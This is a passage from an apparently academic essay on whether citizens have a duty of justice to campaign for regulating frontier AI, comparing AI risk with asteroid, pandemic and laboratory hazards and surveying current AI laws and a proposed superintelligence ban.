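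Shue never fully explained which threats are standard. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, tries to do so by comparing two states in which a man kidnaps and tortures his neighbour. One state has good police and courts and responds properly to the crime. The other has failed for some time to investigate similar crimes in the region. Both victims suffer the same wrong from the torturer, but only the negligent state seems to have violated its victim's human rights. Reeves concludes that a human right is at least a claim to an acceptable background level of risk. It works rather like the standard of care in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable precautions but not to prevent every injury.

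This gives a plausible result for asteroids. Reeves mentions acts of God among the harms people can suffer without anyone wronging them. A state violates people's rights if it has not bothered to look for asteroids, even if none strikes, but not if one strikes despite proper precautions. Somebody still has to decide which level of risk is acceptable, so Shklar's doubts about fixed rules remain.

Much depends on what counts as a "standard" threat. According to Reeves, the philosopher James Nickel emphasises dangers that people have already experienced. On that reading, pandemics are standard threats, but a civilisation-ending asteroid and a loss of control over AI are not, because no human society has experienced either. Pandemics, a natural hazard, would then be a clearer matter of justice than AI. It seems better to ask whether an institution could have foreseen the danger and reduced it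 at reasonable cost, because no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. Reeves's comparison with negligence also supports this test.

Shue also divides the duties that go with a right into duties to avoid depriving people of what they have a right to, to protect them from others who would deprive them, and to aid those who have been deprived. A company that recklessly endangers the public violates the first duty, and a state that lets it do so violates the second. An asteroid does not fit neatly under any of the three, because there is no one to protect people from and, until it strikes, no one to aid. But Shue includes victims of natural disasters among those owed aid, and it would be strange if a state had to rescue survivors but had no duty to prevent the impact. So the state's duty about asteroids is probably best understood as aid given in advance.

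### Four dangers of equal size

We can see what difference the source of a danger makes by holding its size fixed. Suppose that each of the four dangers below has a 1% chance of killing 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, and therefore an expected death toll of eight million.

| Danger | Who creates it | Who fails in a duty | What citizens may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid, with a diligent state | Nobody | Nobody | That the state keep up its work |
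| An asteroid, with a negligent state | Nobody | Officials | A programme to track and divert it |
| A pandemic from a badly supervised laboratory | Researchers | The laboratory and officials | Proper supervision, and no dangerous experiments without it |
| An unauthorised AI system | A company | The company and officials | An accountable decision about the risk, and no deployment without one |

#### The diligent state

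The response to asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example of diligence. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city but not to cause a global catastrophe. In February 2025 astronomers briefly put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at about 3%. According to the European Space Agency's notice *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, it was the most dangerous asteroid discovered in 20 years and prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network to issue its first threat warning. An international observation campaign soon ruled out an impact on Earth.

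Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. Most people expected it to stay out of sight until 2028, but astronomers worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might glimpse it during two short periods in February 2026. ESA points out that the telescope was designed to study distant galaxies and has a very small field of view. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the observations cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's measured position from 700 milliarcseconds to 50. They ruled out the lunar impact and any collision with Earth for the next hundred years.

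NASA (2026) explained that the asteroid had not changed course and that only the agency's knowledge of the orbit had improved. The 3% and the 4% reflected astronomers' uncertainty about a path that was already more or less settled, and the agencies did their duty largely by finding out more. Testing an AI system can reduce uncertainty too, but the risk from AI, unlike the existence of an asteroid, also depends on what people have yet to decide, such as whether to build a more powerful system next year.

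Citizens of a diligent state have nothing to resist, but they still have duties of justice, because Rawls's duty requires people to support just institutions as well as to build missing ones. They should pay the taxes that fund the telescopes and oppose a politician who wants to shut the programme down for no good reason. The strong version of the premise is therefore false even in the case most favourable to it.

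#### The negligent state

Suppose the government knows about the asteroid and does nothing. Citizens can name the officials responsible, demand a defence programme as something they are owed, protest outside the ministry and vote the government out. Nobody created the danger, but the mistake in the middle version of the premise is to infer from this that there is no wrongdoer. The officials do wrong by neglecting the danger, and citizens can resist that neglect.

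The weak version of the premise goes too far in the other direction, because a neglected asteroid threat still differs from the threat of a dangerous AI system. If every official responsible resigned, the asteroid would still be coming. Citizens need the state to build a defence against it, so withholding support from the state may be useless or even harmful. Astronomers who went on strike would increase the danger, and people who refused to pay tax would take money from the programme they wanted. By contrast, if everyone building a dangerous AI system stopped, the danger from that system would largely end.

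The distinction between misfortune and injustice can also break down because an attempt to protect people from a natural hazard may endanger others. The possible impact sites for the asteroid 2024 YR4 lay along a band from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. A mission that pushed an asteroid too gently could move the impact from one country on such a band to another. If India launched a mission that failed in this way and the asteroid hit Nigeria, Nigerians could hardly regard it as just a misfortune. They could complain that another government had gambled with their lives without asking them, which is the same complaint people make about AI companies.

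For pandemics that start in animals, governments have tried to create the kind of institution that the middle version of the premise requires. In May 2025, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly. It commits countries to better prevention and surveillance and to fairer access to vaccines. The members left one of the hardest questions to a separate annex: how countries that share samples of dangerous germs would benefit from the resulting vaccines and drugs. The United States, which had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, stayed out of the agreement.

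The argument about vaccines fits Rawls's remark closely. The virus is a natural fact, but governments and companies decide whether a nurse in Malawi gets a vaccine before or after a healthy young adult in Canada. Citizens who press their governments to join the agreement, or to negotiate a better one, are helping to establish an institution that does not yet fully exist. The second part of Rawls's duty describes this kind of action, and it applies whether or not anyone created the disease.

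#### The laboratory

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after the disease had disappeared from the wild. She worked in the same building as a laboratory that studied the virus. The laboratory was almost certainly the source of her infection, although investigators never agreed on how the virus reached her. Smallpox is a natural disease, but human activity almost certainly exposed her to it.

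The modern dispute concerns experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say health officials can learn from this work which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics reply that this knowledge is not worth the risk of an accident that could start a pandemic. The American government stopped funding some of this research in 2014, resumed funding in 2017 under a new review system, and in May 2025 ordered a halt to funding for dangerous experiments until it had a stricter policy.

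If a virus laboratory like this is badly supervised, the complaint against it has the same structure as the complaint about unauthorised AI. Researchers create a danger for people who had no say in it, and the state fails to make anyone accountable for approving it. The natural duty of justice should therefore apply to both.

The researchers have a defence that an AI company could also use. They take risks to protect people from natural pandemics, so stopping them might leave the public in greater danger overall. This is sometimes a good reason for the public to accept an experiment, but it does not justify the researchers deciding alone, since they are likely to overrate the value of their own work and the people at risk may weigh the two dangers differently.

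Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The answer matters a good deal for blame and compensation, but it matters less than people tend to assume when they ask whether the pandemic was a misfortune or an injustice. Better supervision of laboratories and better preparation for natural outbreaks are both worth demanding whichever is true, because the next pandemic could start either way.

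### Whether injustice makes the AI duty weightier

Suppose a woman with one free evening a week can join one of two local groups. One is campaigning against her government's neglect of a dangerous asteroid, and the other against its failure to control a dangerous AI system. Each danger has a 1% chance of killing 800 million people, and the groups are equally likely to succeed. If injustice makes a duty weightier, perhaps she ought to join the AI group.

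Valentini holds that duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence when the stakes are the same. This doesn't settle the woman's choice, because the government's neglect has made the asteroid a matter of justice too. Her duty to act on AI would be more stringent only if the state were already dealing with the asteroid properly, and then she would have little left to do about the asteroid.

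Another suggestion is that endangering people is worse than failing to save them. This principle is widely accepted, and it explains why the developers have a stricter duty than the asteroid officials. But the woman is not a developer. She is more like someone who passes a child drowning in a pond, and she must pull him out if she can. It hardly matters whether he slipped or somebody pushed him, because a push makes the person who did it seriously blameworthy but does not make the child's life more valuable to save.

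A citizen's own involvement might make some difference to her duty. If Shrader-Frechette's ranking of citizens' responsibility is right, an American voter could have a somewhat stronger duty to act on AI than on an asteroid, but a Kenyan would not, because she had no part in electing the American government.

The complaint about unchecked power may also favour the AI group, but by less than it first appears. If only one government had rockets that could divert the asteroid, everyone else would depend on its officials, who might save them or not as they pleased.

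We can test how much this adds by changing the numbers. Suppose the chance that the asteroid will strike rises to 2%, while the chance of an AI catastrophe stays at 1%. Expected deaths are now 16 million from the asteroid and still eight million from AI. Choosing the AI group because its cause involved a worse injustice would mean accepting eight million more expected deaths, and it is very hard to believe that justice requires this. The additional injustice could reasonably decide between dangers that are about equal, but it doesn't seem to outweigh a large difference in expected deaths.

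In reality the dangers are far from equal. No known asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe has close to a 1% chance of hitting Earth in the next hundred years. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI well above 1%, although their estimates are unreliable. People who think AI is the more urgent problem should therefore usually argue that it is more dangerous or more neglected, not that it is more unjust. The prospects of success also differ. Nobody makes money from an asteroid, so campaigners for planetary defence face indifference but no opposing industry. Campaigners against an AI company face a rich opponent, but they can demand that the company pay for its own safety measures, whereas taxpayers have to pay to divert an asteroid.

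The sixth premise is therefore false as stated. A better version would say that a natural hazard is not in itself an injustice, but that a state's serious neglect of it can be. This change does not affect the main argument's conclusion, which never depended on the premise. It does remove the suggestion that citizens have a duty of justice to act on AI but only a duty of kindness to act on pandemics and asteroids. Someone who already spends his free evenings pressing a negligent government to prepare for the next pandemic may be doing as much for justice as someone who campaigns about AI, and he would need a further reason to switch causes.

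## Who is bound and how much they must do

Most people live in countries where nobody is building frontier AI, and most have little time for politics. If the duty of justice covers all of them, we need to know which institutions each person must support, and how much each must do when others do nothing.

### Institutions that apply to a person

Rawls says that people must support the just institutions that "apply" to them, but he does not explain when an institution applies to someone. Simmons pressed this point in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). He imagined a group in Montana setting up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs for philosophers and pays them special unemployment benefits. It distributes the benefits justly and funds them with philosophers' dues. It then expands eastward and asks Simmons to pay. The Institute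 is for philosophers and he is one, so in a weak sense it applies to him, but he thinks he owes it nothing.

If he owes nothing because he never joined the Institute or accepted its help, citizens who never joined their state or accepted its help might owe it nothing either. Political duties would then be acquired obligations, and Rawls's natural duty would not explain them.

Waldron replies that calling an institution just can mean both that it treats its members fairly and that it does something justice requires. The Institute is just only in the first sense, since justice does not require anyone to give philosophers extra help. Suppose the Montanans had instead founded an institute for homeless people, who were entitled to much more than the state gave them. Waldron thinks we might all have to send a cheque if it was effective and no other organisation was dealing with the problem. He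 admits that this is uncomfortable, but wonders how much of the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

The condition about other organisations matters a good deal for AI because several groups campaign on it and they want different things, from a licensing system to a ban on superintelligence. Waldron thinks an institution can claim people's support only if it is just, effective and legitimate. An institution is legitimate, in his sense, if there is a good reason to choose it over its rivals. Most states meet this last condition easily because they have no serious rival in their territory, but the AI campaign groups do not. A citizen has a duty to help create an institution that can decide how much risk companies may impose, but she may choose which group to work with. If one of them writes to her, she does not owe it a donation, even if its cause is just.

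### Insiders and outsiders

Waldron also has to explain why a New Zealander owes more to New Zealand's institutions than to equally just ones in France. He imagines a father, Hobbes, who divides a cake equally among his five children while Calvin, the boy next door, watches. Calvin says that if everyone should get an equal amount, he should have a slice too. Hobbes answers that his principle covers only his own children. This may be fair, for example if Calvin's parents have already given him some cake.

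Waldron calls a principle like this "range-limited". Its insiders are the people whose claims it exists to settle. If a just institution administers the principle, insiders must accept its decisions, while outsiders must only not undermine it. For example, New Zealand's courts and tax offices exist to do justice among people in New Zealand, so a New Zealander has a relationship to them that a Frenchman lacks.

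He illustrates the outsider's duty with the bombing of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship that the environmental group Greenpeace had used to disrupt French nuclear tests in the Pacific. In July 1985 French agents blew up the ship in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. French officials then hindered the police investigation, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. After the agents were convicted, France persuaded the British and American governments to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release them.

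The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no legal system, so Waldron concentrates on how French officials later obstructed the country's courts. The officials had never agreed to respect those courts and had probably gained nothing from them, so neither consent nor fairness can explain why the obstruction was wrong. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

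Suppose the United States had a fair and effective system for licensing frontier AI. An accountant in Kenya, as an outsider, would not have to help run or pay for it, but neither she nor her government should sabotage it. If Kenya offered AI companies a refuge from the American rules, it would undermine American regulators much as France undermined New Zealand's courts.

At present, though, the main problem is that the right institutions are missing. Waldron's explanation of why justice can have a limited range suggests what the accountant should do. He follows Immanuel Kant, who argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side must set up a common legal order, because otherwise each will act on their own idea of justice and they will fight. Neighbours should do this first, since their conflicts are the most frequent and dangerous. But these arrangements are provisional, and people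 must extend them as they begin to affect others further away.

A company that risks human extinction affects Kenyans as much as Californians, so an institution for approving that risk should cover the whole world. The accountant, an outsider to the American Congress, would be an insider to this institution. Rawls's duty to help establish missing institutions therefore applies to her, even though no company in her country creates the danger. She might fulfill it by asking her member of parliament to support a treaty.

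She may also have a complaint if Americans design their institutions without her. Waldron accepts that outsiders can sometimes justly demand to be treated as insiders. He imagines a Bangladeshi who interferes with a rich country's system of distribution because he wants to replace it with a fairer global one. Waldron suggests that there may be no moral basis for condemning him. Similarly, Kenyans campaigning for a treaty would owe little deference to an American law that protected only Americans from AI. This exception is narrow because it covers only interference that brings the wider institution closer.

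### A weak duty

Even if the duty covers the accountant, it may not require much of her. Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, calls a duty "weak" if there is a limit to how much it can demand of a person, and "strong" if there is not. He argues that Rawls needs a strong duty, because states require citizens to pay taxes and sometimes to risk their lives in war. People in Rawls's original position care mainly about their own interests, so they would accept such burdens in return for benefits they could not do without, such as public order and defence, but not for a vague idea of the general good.

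A duty that depends on benefits binds only the people who receive them, and they owe it to the fellow citizens who provide them, so it is not a natural duty, which everyone owes to everyone. Klosko concludes that no natural duty to support the state is strong enough to keep a state going. He prefers a strong duty that is not natural, and bases it on a version of the principle of fairness that applies whether or not people have voluntarily accepted the benefits.

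This criticism weakens the argument about AI less than it weakens Rawls's account of obedience. Klosko accepts that the duty to help create just institutions can be natural, since nobody can have benefited from an institution that does not exist. He insists only that the duty is weak, and the argument about AI relies only on a duty to act when the burden is reasonable. A weak duty could require somebody to give up an evening a month, but hardly to sell her house to pay for a campaign.

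Once an international authority existed, people might owe more under Klosko's principle of fairness. He accepts that people can have obligations to citizens of another country who provide them with indispensable benefits, such as protection from invasion or severe environmental damage. He expects such cases to be rare, because a country claiming support must show that the people it helps could not lead bearable lives without that help. In the mid-1980s, for example, New Zealand kept ships with nuclear weapons out of its harbours while the Western allies' nuclear forces protected it. Klosko doubts that the allies could have proved that New Zealanders needed this protection to survive.

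An authority that prevented an AI catastrophe might pass his test, and people everywhere might then have to make considerable sacrifices to support it. Before it exists, they owe only modest help in creating it. This is awkward because an institution needs more help before it is built than once it can collect taxes.

### Valentini on fair shares

Valentini thinks the duty is lighter still. She argues that it requires less of people as their society becomes more unjust, if the injustice persists because others refuse to do their part.

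She writes about distributive justice, particularly poverty. No individual can end poverty throughout a society, because that would require controlling what millions of other people do. The duty to end it therefore falls first on the state, and citizens have a derivative duty to do their fair share of reforming the state. If taxes on the rich are too low, for instance, justice requires the rich to campaign for higher taxes rather than give privately to the poor. The argument about AI has the same structure, since no citizen can license or forbid an AI system on her own.

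#### When most people do their part

Valentini illustrates the point with a university where nobody's contract allows them to cover for an absent colleague. When someone is away, the university cancels classes and students get their marks late. All the staff should help reform this system, but only 70% do. With a little extra effort, the 70% could achieve the reform without the rest.

She thinks this extra effort would be admirable, but that the students have no right to it. If the 70% do only their fair share, the students should complain about the university and the 30% who did nothing. The students should be grateful if the 70% do more, and gratitude would be odd if the 70% already owed them that work.

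If the staff's roles included covering for one another, however, and Tom failed to attend an important meeting about reform, Sam would owe it to the students to go in his place. Citizenship might work the same way in a country with a strong tradition of solidarity, but Valentini suspects that British citizenship does not.

Valentini argues that high stakes make a duty weightier but do not give anyone the right to demand that we fulfil it. This is her answer to the objection that late marks are trivial while poverty can kill. When lives are at stake, the 70% may have a very weighty duty to do more, but she classifies it as a duty of beneficence.

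#### When most people do nothing

Valentini then supposes that 70% of the population will not do their share. John, a British shopkeeper, has come to believe that his country is unjust. His fair share would be to give part of his income to campaigns for reform, which would mean putting off refurbishing his shop. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and John is virtually certain that there will be too few. Valentini argues that demanding his money anyway would be wasteful and unfair, and that justice therefore does not require him to give it.

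If everybody is in John's position, nobody violates a duty of justice, although together they could have succeeded. Valentini accepts this result and defends it with another example. A boulder traps a couple in a cave while some tourists are having a picnic outside. The tourists could easily move the boulder together, but none is willing to help, and they all know it. Since one person pushing alone would achieve nothing, Valentini concludes that none of them has a duty to push. She thinks they are bad people, but that none of them is individually responsible for the brain damage the couple suffer.

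Valentini limits this excuse to cases where a reasonable person could foresee with a high degree of certainty that the effort would be pointless. Anyone who is merely in doubt still has to act. She also thinks people should usually signal that they are willing to do their share, because otherwise a whole town of willing people might stay at home, each thinking that the others would not come.

People who are partly responsible for an injustice may have to campaign even when they are virtually certain to fail, if this is the most credible way to express regret. Someone who is excused from a duty of justice also saves money he would otherwise have had to spend, so his duty of beneficence can be more demanding. If John had paid his share of the reform, giving more than £200 to Oxfam would have been a considerable sacrifice. Since he hasn't, he can easily afford to give more, and Valentini thinks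 he should.

This excuse requires near-certainty that a campaign will find too few supporters, which is hard for Americans to have about AI regulation. Many of the people who tell pollsters that AI is developing too quickly will never write a letter or attend a meeting, but there are so many of them that a campaign might still find enough supporters.

The Kenyan accountant has more reason to expect failure. In one of Valentini's examples, a small country sets aside money to help build just global institutions, and the money is wasted when other states withdraw. Valentini adds that when global efforts fail in this way, there may be nobody to blame. She thinks blaming the United Nations for failing to achieve global justice would be like blaming a two-year-old for failing to lift a piano. AI differs from global poverty in this respect because a few governments have power over most of the leading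 developers. The American and Chinese governments would have no excuse, even if every Kenyan and every American had one.

### Whether people must do more than their share

Rawls might not limit people to a fair share of the work of creating just institutions. In one of his statements of the duty, he says people must do their share in existing just institutions, but the only limit he mentions on helping to create missing ones is cost. Someone who has done her fair share of campaigning could often do twice as much at little cost, and Rawls doesn't state an exception for her.

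Valentini could answer that nobody has a right to the extra work, so it cannot be a matter of justice, however Rawls phrased the duty. This answer is convincing only if people in danger have a right to no more than a fair share from each of us. They may instead have a claim on anyone who can protect them without an unreasonable burden. The university example does not refute this, because late marks are not serious enough to support such a claim.

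Ashford (2003) gives some support to this alternative in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, arguing that, in the world as it is, contractualist duties to people in need are not much less demanding than utilitarian ones. If she is right, a person in danger could reasonably object to someone who stopped after doing their fair share when they could easily have done more. Valentini cites Ashford for the view that justice may require more than a fair share when lives are at stake.

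Michael Kates takes a position between these two, as Valentini describes it. He agrees with her that fairness does not require us to make up for other people's failures, but he thinks the natural duty of mutual aid can require it when people have urgent needs. Unlike her, he counts mutual aid as part of justice. Kates and Valentini might therefore tell the same citizen to do the same extra work, but they would disagree about whether other people could demand it of her or should thank her for it.

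Valentini's position faces a more serious threat. She relies on beneficence to require what justice does not, but the philosopher Liam Murphy argues that beneficence requires each person to do only a fair share. If he is right, beneficence doesn't require people to make up for what others fail to do either. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss his view using a version of Peter Singer's pond example. Ten children are drowning and ten adults are standing on the shore, so each adult should rescue one child, but nine adults walk away. Intuitively, the remaining adult should save all ten children if she can do so without unreasonable sacrifice, just as she should if a fallen tree had kept the other nine from reaching the water.

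Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies of this kind, though he would apply it to repeated ones. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply with a case in which one adult effortlessly saves all ten children. If each person's duty were fixed at the start, the other nine adults would each still have a duty to save a child, although no child would be left in the water. This is absurd, so what we must do depends partly on what others have already done.

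Murphy might reply that duties shrink when others do more but do not grow when others do less. This would avoid the absurdity, but it would not give the adult on the shore a good reason to leave nine children to drown. Finley argues that people who leave work undone are unfair to those who take it up, and the nine adults who left are unfair to her. That gives her reason to resent them, but not to abandon the children.

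These arguments make it likely that people sometimes have to do more than their fair share when lives are at stake, but they do not show that anyone has to do something useless. Kugelberg and Stemplowska set aside cases in which rescuing even one child would take all ten adults, which are the ones that resemble Valentini's cave.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, challenges the excuse of futility by arguing that the duty to combat injustice does not depend solely or primarily on the likelihood of success. Even if a campaign against a powerful AI company fails, it can help to stop injustices from growing and keep people aware of them. This is a good reason to count those effects as success too, but it does not give John a reason to spend money that would achieve neither victory nor any of those effects.

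### If beneficence does most of the work

On Valentini's view, much of what people should do about AI would be a matter of beneficence, at least while most of their fellow citizens do nothing. That removes much of the difference between AI and natural hazards, because beneficence, like the Samaritan duty, does not depend on what caused the danger.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska have an example that supports this. Someone uses a sick dog to infect five people with rabies, while another five people catch it by chance from a stray. The attacker has wronged only his own victims, but all ten patients should have an equal chance of timely treatment. Similarly, a volunteer acting from beneficence would have no reason to prefer a campaign about AI to an equally useful one about asteroids or pandemics. If officials had wrongly neglected the natural hazard, that would matter only because it would probably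 leave more for volunteers to do.

Beneficence also leaves people some choice about whom to help and how. Valentini thinks it can require political action, but only where reforming institutions is clearly the most effective way to help. This is seldom clear for AI. A donor who pays for mosquito nets has a fairly good idea of what the money will achieve, but someone who writes to a legislator about AI has very little idea of what the letter will achieve. A person might therefore fulfil the duty of beneficence without ever doing anything about AI.

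This is a problem for anyone who hoped that the natural duty of justice would explain why AI in particular calls for political action. They could avoid it by agreeing with Kates that justice includes mutual aid, or with Ashford that it can require more than a fair share. But AI isn't special on either view, since people threatened by a neglected asteroid have urgent needs too. The remaining difference is that wrongdoers may owe compensation to the people they harm, so the victims of a reckless AI company could sue it, whereas the victims of an asteroid could at most sue the officials who had ignored it.

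### Four hours a month

Suppose a nurse has four free hours a month, or 48 a year. She lives in a constituency with 60,000 adults, and it would take 12,000 hours of volunteer work in one year to persuade its legislator to support a licensing law for frontier AI. Real campaigns have no exact threshold, but assuming one makes the disagreement about fair shares easier to see. If the adults shared the work equally, each would have to do 12 minutes a year.

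| Adults who take part | Total hours if each does only a fair share | Time each must give for the campaign to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 12,000 | 12 minutes |
| 42,000 | 8,400 | About 17 minutes |
| 600 | 120 | 20 hours |
| 100 | 20 | 120 hours |

If the nurse expects 70% of the adults to take part, each participant must spend about five more minutes for the effort to succeed. Valentini would say that justice requires the 12 minutes and beneficence the other five. At this level of participation it hardly matters who is right, because anyone who writes a letter to the legislator will probably spend 17 minutes on it.

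If she expects only 600 people to take part, it matters a lot which view is right. If each does only a fair share, they will complete 1% of the work and the campaign will fail. They could complete all of it if each gave 20 hours a year, or an hour and 40 minutes a month, which is less than half the nurse's free time. On Valentini's view, justice would require at most 12 minutes a year from her, and perhaps nothing. Beneficence would require the 20 hours, unless she could do more good elsewhere. If Rawls's duty is limited only by how much it burdens her, justice would also require the 20 hours, since they are not a great burden.

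With only 100 participants, each would have to give ten hours a month, which the nurse does not have. Even if all 100 gave 48 hours a year, they would do only 40% of the work. If she could be nearly certain that no one else would join and that a failed campaign would achieve nothing, she would have no duty to take part and should probably give her time to something more useful.

In practice, she will not know how many people to expect. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that 600 will come forward. The campaign will probably fail, but she cannot be nearly certain that it will, so Valentini's excuse does not apply. She should at least go to the first meeting, or announce that she will give 20 hours if 599 other people promise to do the same. Such a promise is almost no burden to her, and it helps solve the problem Valentini describes, in which willing people stay home because they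 don't know that others are willing too. If only a dozen people turn up, she has lost one evening and can reconsider.

The nurse's 12 minutes might also make no difference because so many others take part, for example if her neighbours have already promised 15,000 hours. Valentini notes that a moderate amount of free-riding often does little damage to a public good, but she does not accept this as an excuse. The nurse may decline to contribute if so few others do their part that her time would be wasted, but she may not leave the work to others because she can rely on them to do it.

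None of these figures depends on the subject of the campaign. If the legislator were instead deciding whether to fund a telescope to find dangerous asteroids, and persuading him took the same amount of work, the nurse would have to do just as much.

### People with more power or responsibility

The excuse of futility is meant for people like John, who can achieve nothing without many others. It is much harder for powerful people to use. A senator who chairs the right committee can call a hearing on AI without waiting for 600 volunteers. A popular musician might persuade 600 people to volunteer by mentioning the campaign at a concert, which could be enough for it to succeed in the nurse's constituency. Valentini makes a similar exception for states, suggesting that the United States and China could not dismiss their own efforts as pointless in the way a small country might.

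Some jobs also require people to do more than their fair share. A civil servant responsible for the safety of new technologies may have to deal with a danger that another department has ignored, just as Sam has to go to the meeting that Tom missed. If her role includes this, the public can demand it of her as a matter of justice, whereas they could only ask it of the nurse.

Fair shares need not be equal either. Valentini leaves open whether they should reflect people's ability to help, the benefits they have gained from an injustice and their part in causing it. On any of these measures, a wealthy investor in AI companies would owe more than the nurse, and so might the companies' engineers. A lobbyist who had helped to defeat an AI safety law might have to campaign publicly for a new one, even if it had no chance of passing, because few people would believe his regret if he expressed it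 only in private.

Buddeberg spreads responsibility more widely. She draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone who takes part in the processes that sustain an injustice shares responsibility for ending it. In Young's main example, the exploitation of workers in sweatshops, this includes states, companies, consumers and the workers themselves. People's responsibilities vary with their position and their power to act. Victims may understand the injustice best and have the strongest motive to end it, but they often have little power and need help from people who are better off.

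This fits AI risk reasonably well, since nearly everyone is a potential victim, including powerful people such as senators. Powerful people may also have more to lose. The nurse can refuse to make great sacrifices because her duty is weak and she never chose it. A senator who avoids holding a hearing for fear of losing a large donation is in a different position, because she chose to run for office and accepted its burdens along with its powers.

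## Advocating regulation

Campaigning for a law is the most direct way to fulfil the second part of Rawls's duty, because the law would create the missing institution. An engineer who resigns in protest helps to create one only if her resignation leads somebody else to act. A law can also apply to every company, including those not yet founded.

Citizens have helped to control a dangerous technology before. From late 1958, families around St Louis, Missouri, sent their children's milk teeth to scientists who were measuring how much radioactive strontium from nuclear tests was getting into people's bones. In 1961 the scientists reported that the levels had risen, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere. The teeth were only one influence on the treaty, but sending them took each family almost no effort. The treaty also protected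 people in countries that had no nuclear weapons and no say in the tests.

### What a just institution would need

To correct the injustice of unauthorised risk, an institution would first have to provide public authorisation, in which somebody accountable decides how much risk companies may create and can refuse permission. An agency could make the individual decisions, as aviation regulators do, if a legislature sets its powers and can change them. The agency should consider all the companies' risks together, since risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in total.

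The institution also has to enforce its limits. If a company could ignore a refusal and pay a fine smaller than its profit, the public would still depend on the company's goodwill.

Independent checks are necessary because AI companies know the most about their systems and gain the most from a favourable assessment. Inspectors should have a right to see the evidence without needing the companies' permission. The regulator needs oversight too. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in the 1970s, partly because critics doubted that one body could do both jobs honestly.

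People harmed by an accident should be able to get redress. Otherwise they bear the harm from experiments that profit others. No court can compensate anyone for extinction, so this condition matters mainly for smaller accidents, but the prospect of paying compensation for those may make a company more careful about larger ones. People abroad need a say in regulation because they face the same danger and cannot vote for the legislature. A treaty would give them the most secure say, though a national regulator could begin by sharing its findings with other governments and hearing their objections.

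### Existing laws

Four laws come closest to governing the catastrophic risks of frontier AI.

| Law | Applies from | Main duties of the largest developers | Public approval needed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | No |
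| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce their "systemic" risks and report serious incidents | No |

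None of the four provides public authorisation. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its safety framework, but the company writes the framework and so chooses the limit that the state enforces. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits this ban. According to a November 2026 report in The Paypers, a financial technology publication, the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That fine is less than the average daily revenue of any developer the law covers.

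The EU has stronger powers. The European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies' duties mostly concern models they put on the European market. If a company trained a dangerous model in California and used it only in its own laboratories, the Commission could do little about it.

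Independent checks are improving. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The European Commission can also evaluate models itself, with help from a panel of scientists. Redress is weaker, although a separate EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI. Foreigners get very little control over AI companies from these laws. Kenyans, for example, get none from the EU's law, which gives European voters some control over American companies.

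In early 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticised AI laws for ignoring the danger of losing control. This was largely fair then, but it is less so now that SB 53 and the code of practice the EU published in July 2025 address that danger. Citizens have good reason to defend the new laws against repeal while asking for more, because an accountable body would need the information these laws produce.

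### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. Development of such systems would pause until the department had made its rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of AI companies support the bill, but said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of Congress, which may improve its chances, though the President could still veto it.

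The bill does well on authorisation and enforcement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years and a "corporate death penalty". The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including while companies use them only internally. A board of experts would give it independent advice, although advice is a weak check on an agency with so much power. The summary does not mention compensation for people harmed by AI systems. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, which would protect Kenyans but not guarantee them any part in setting the terms.

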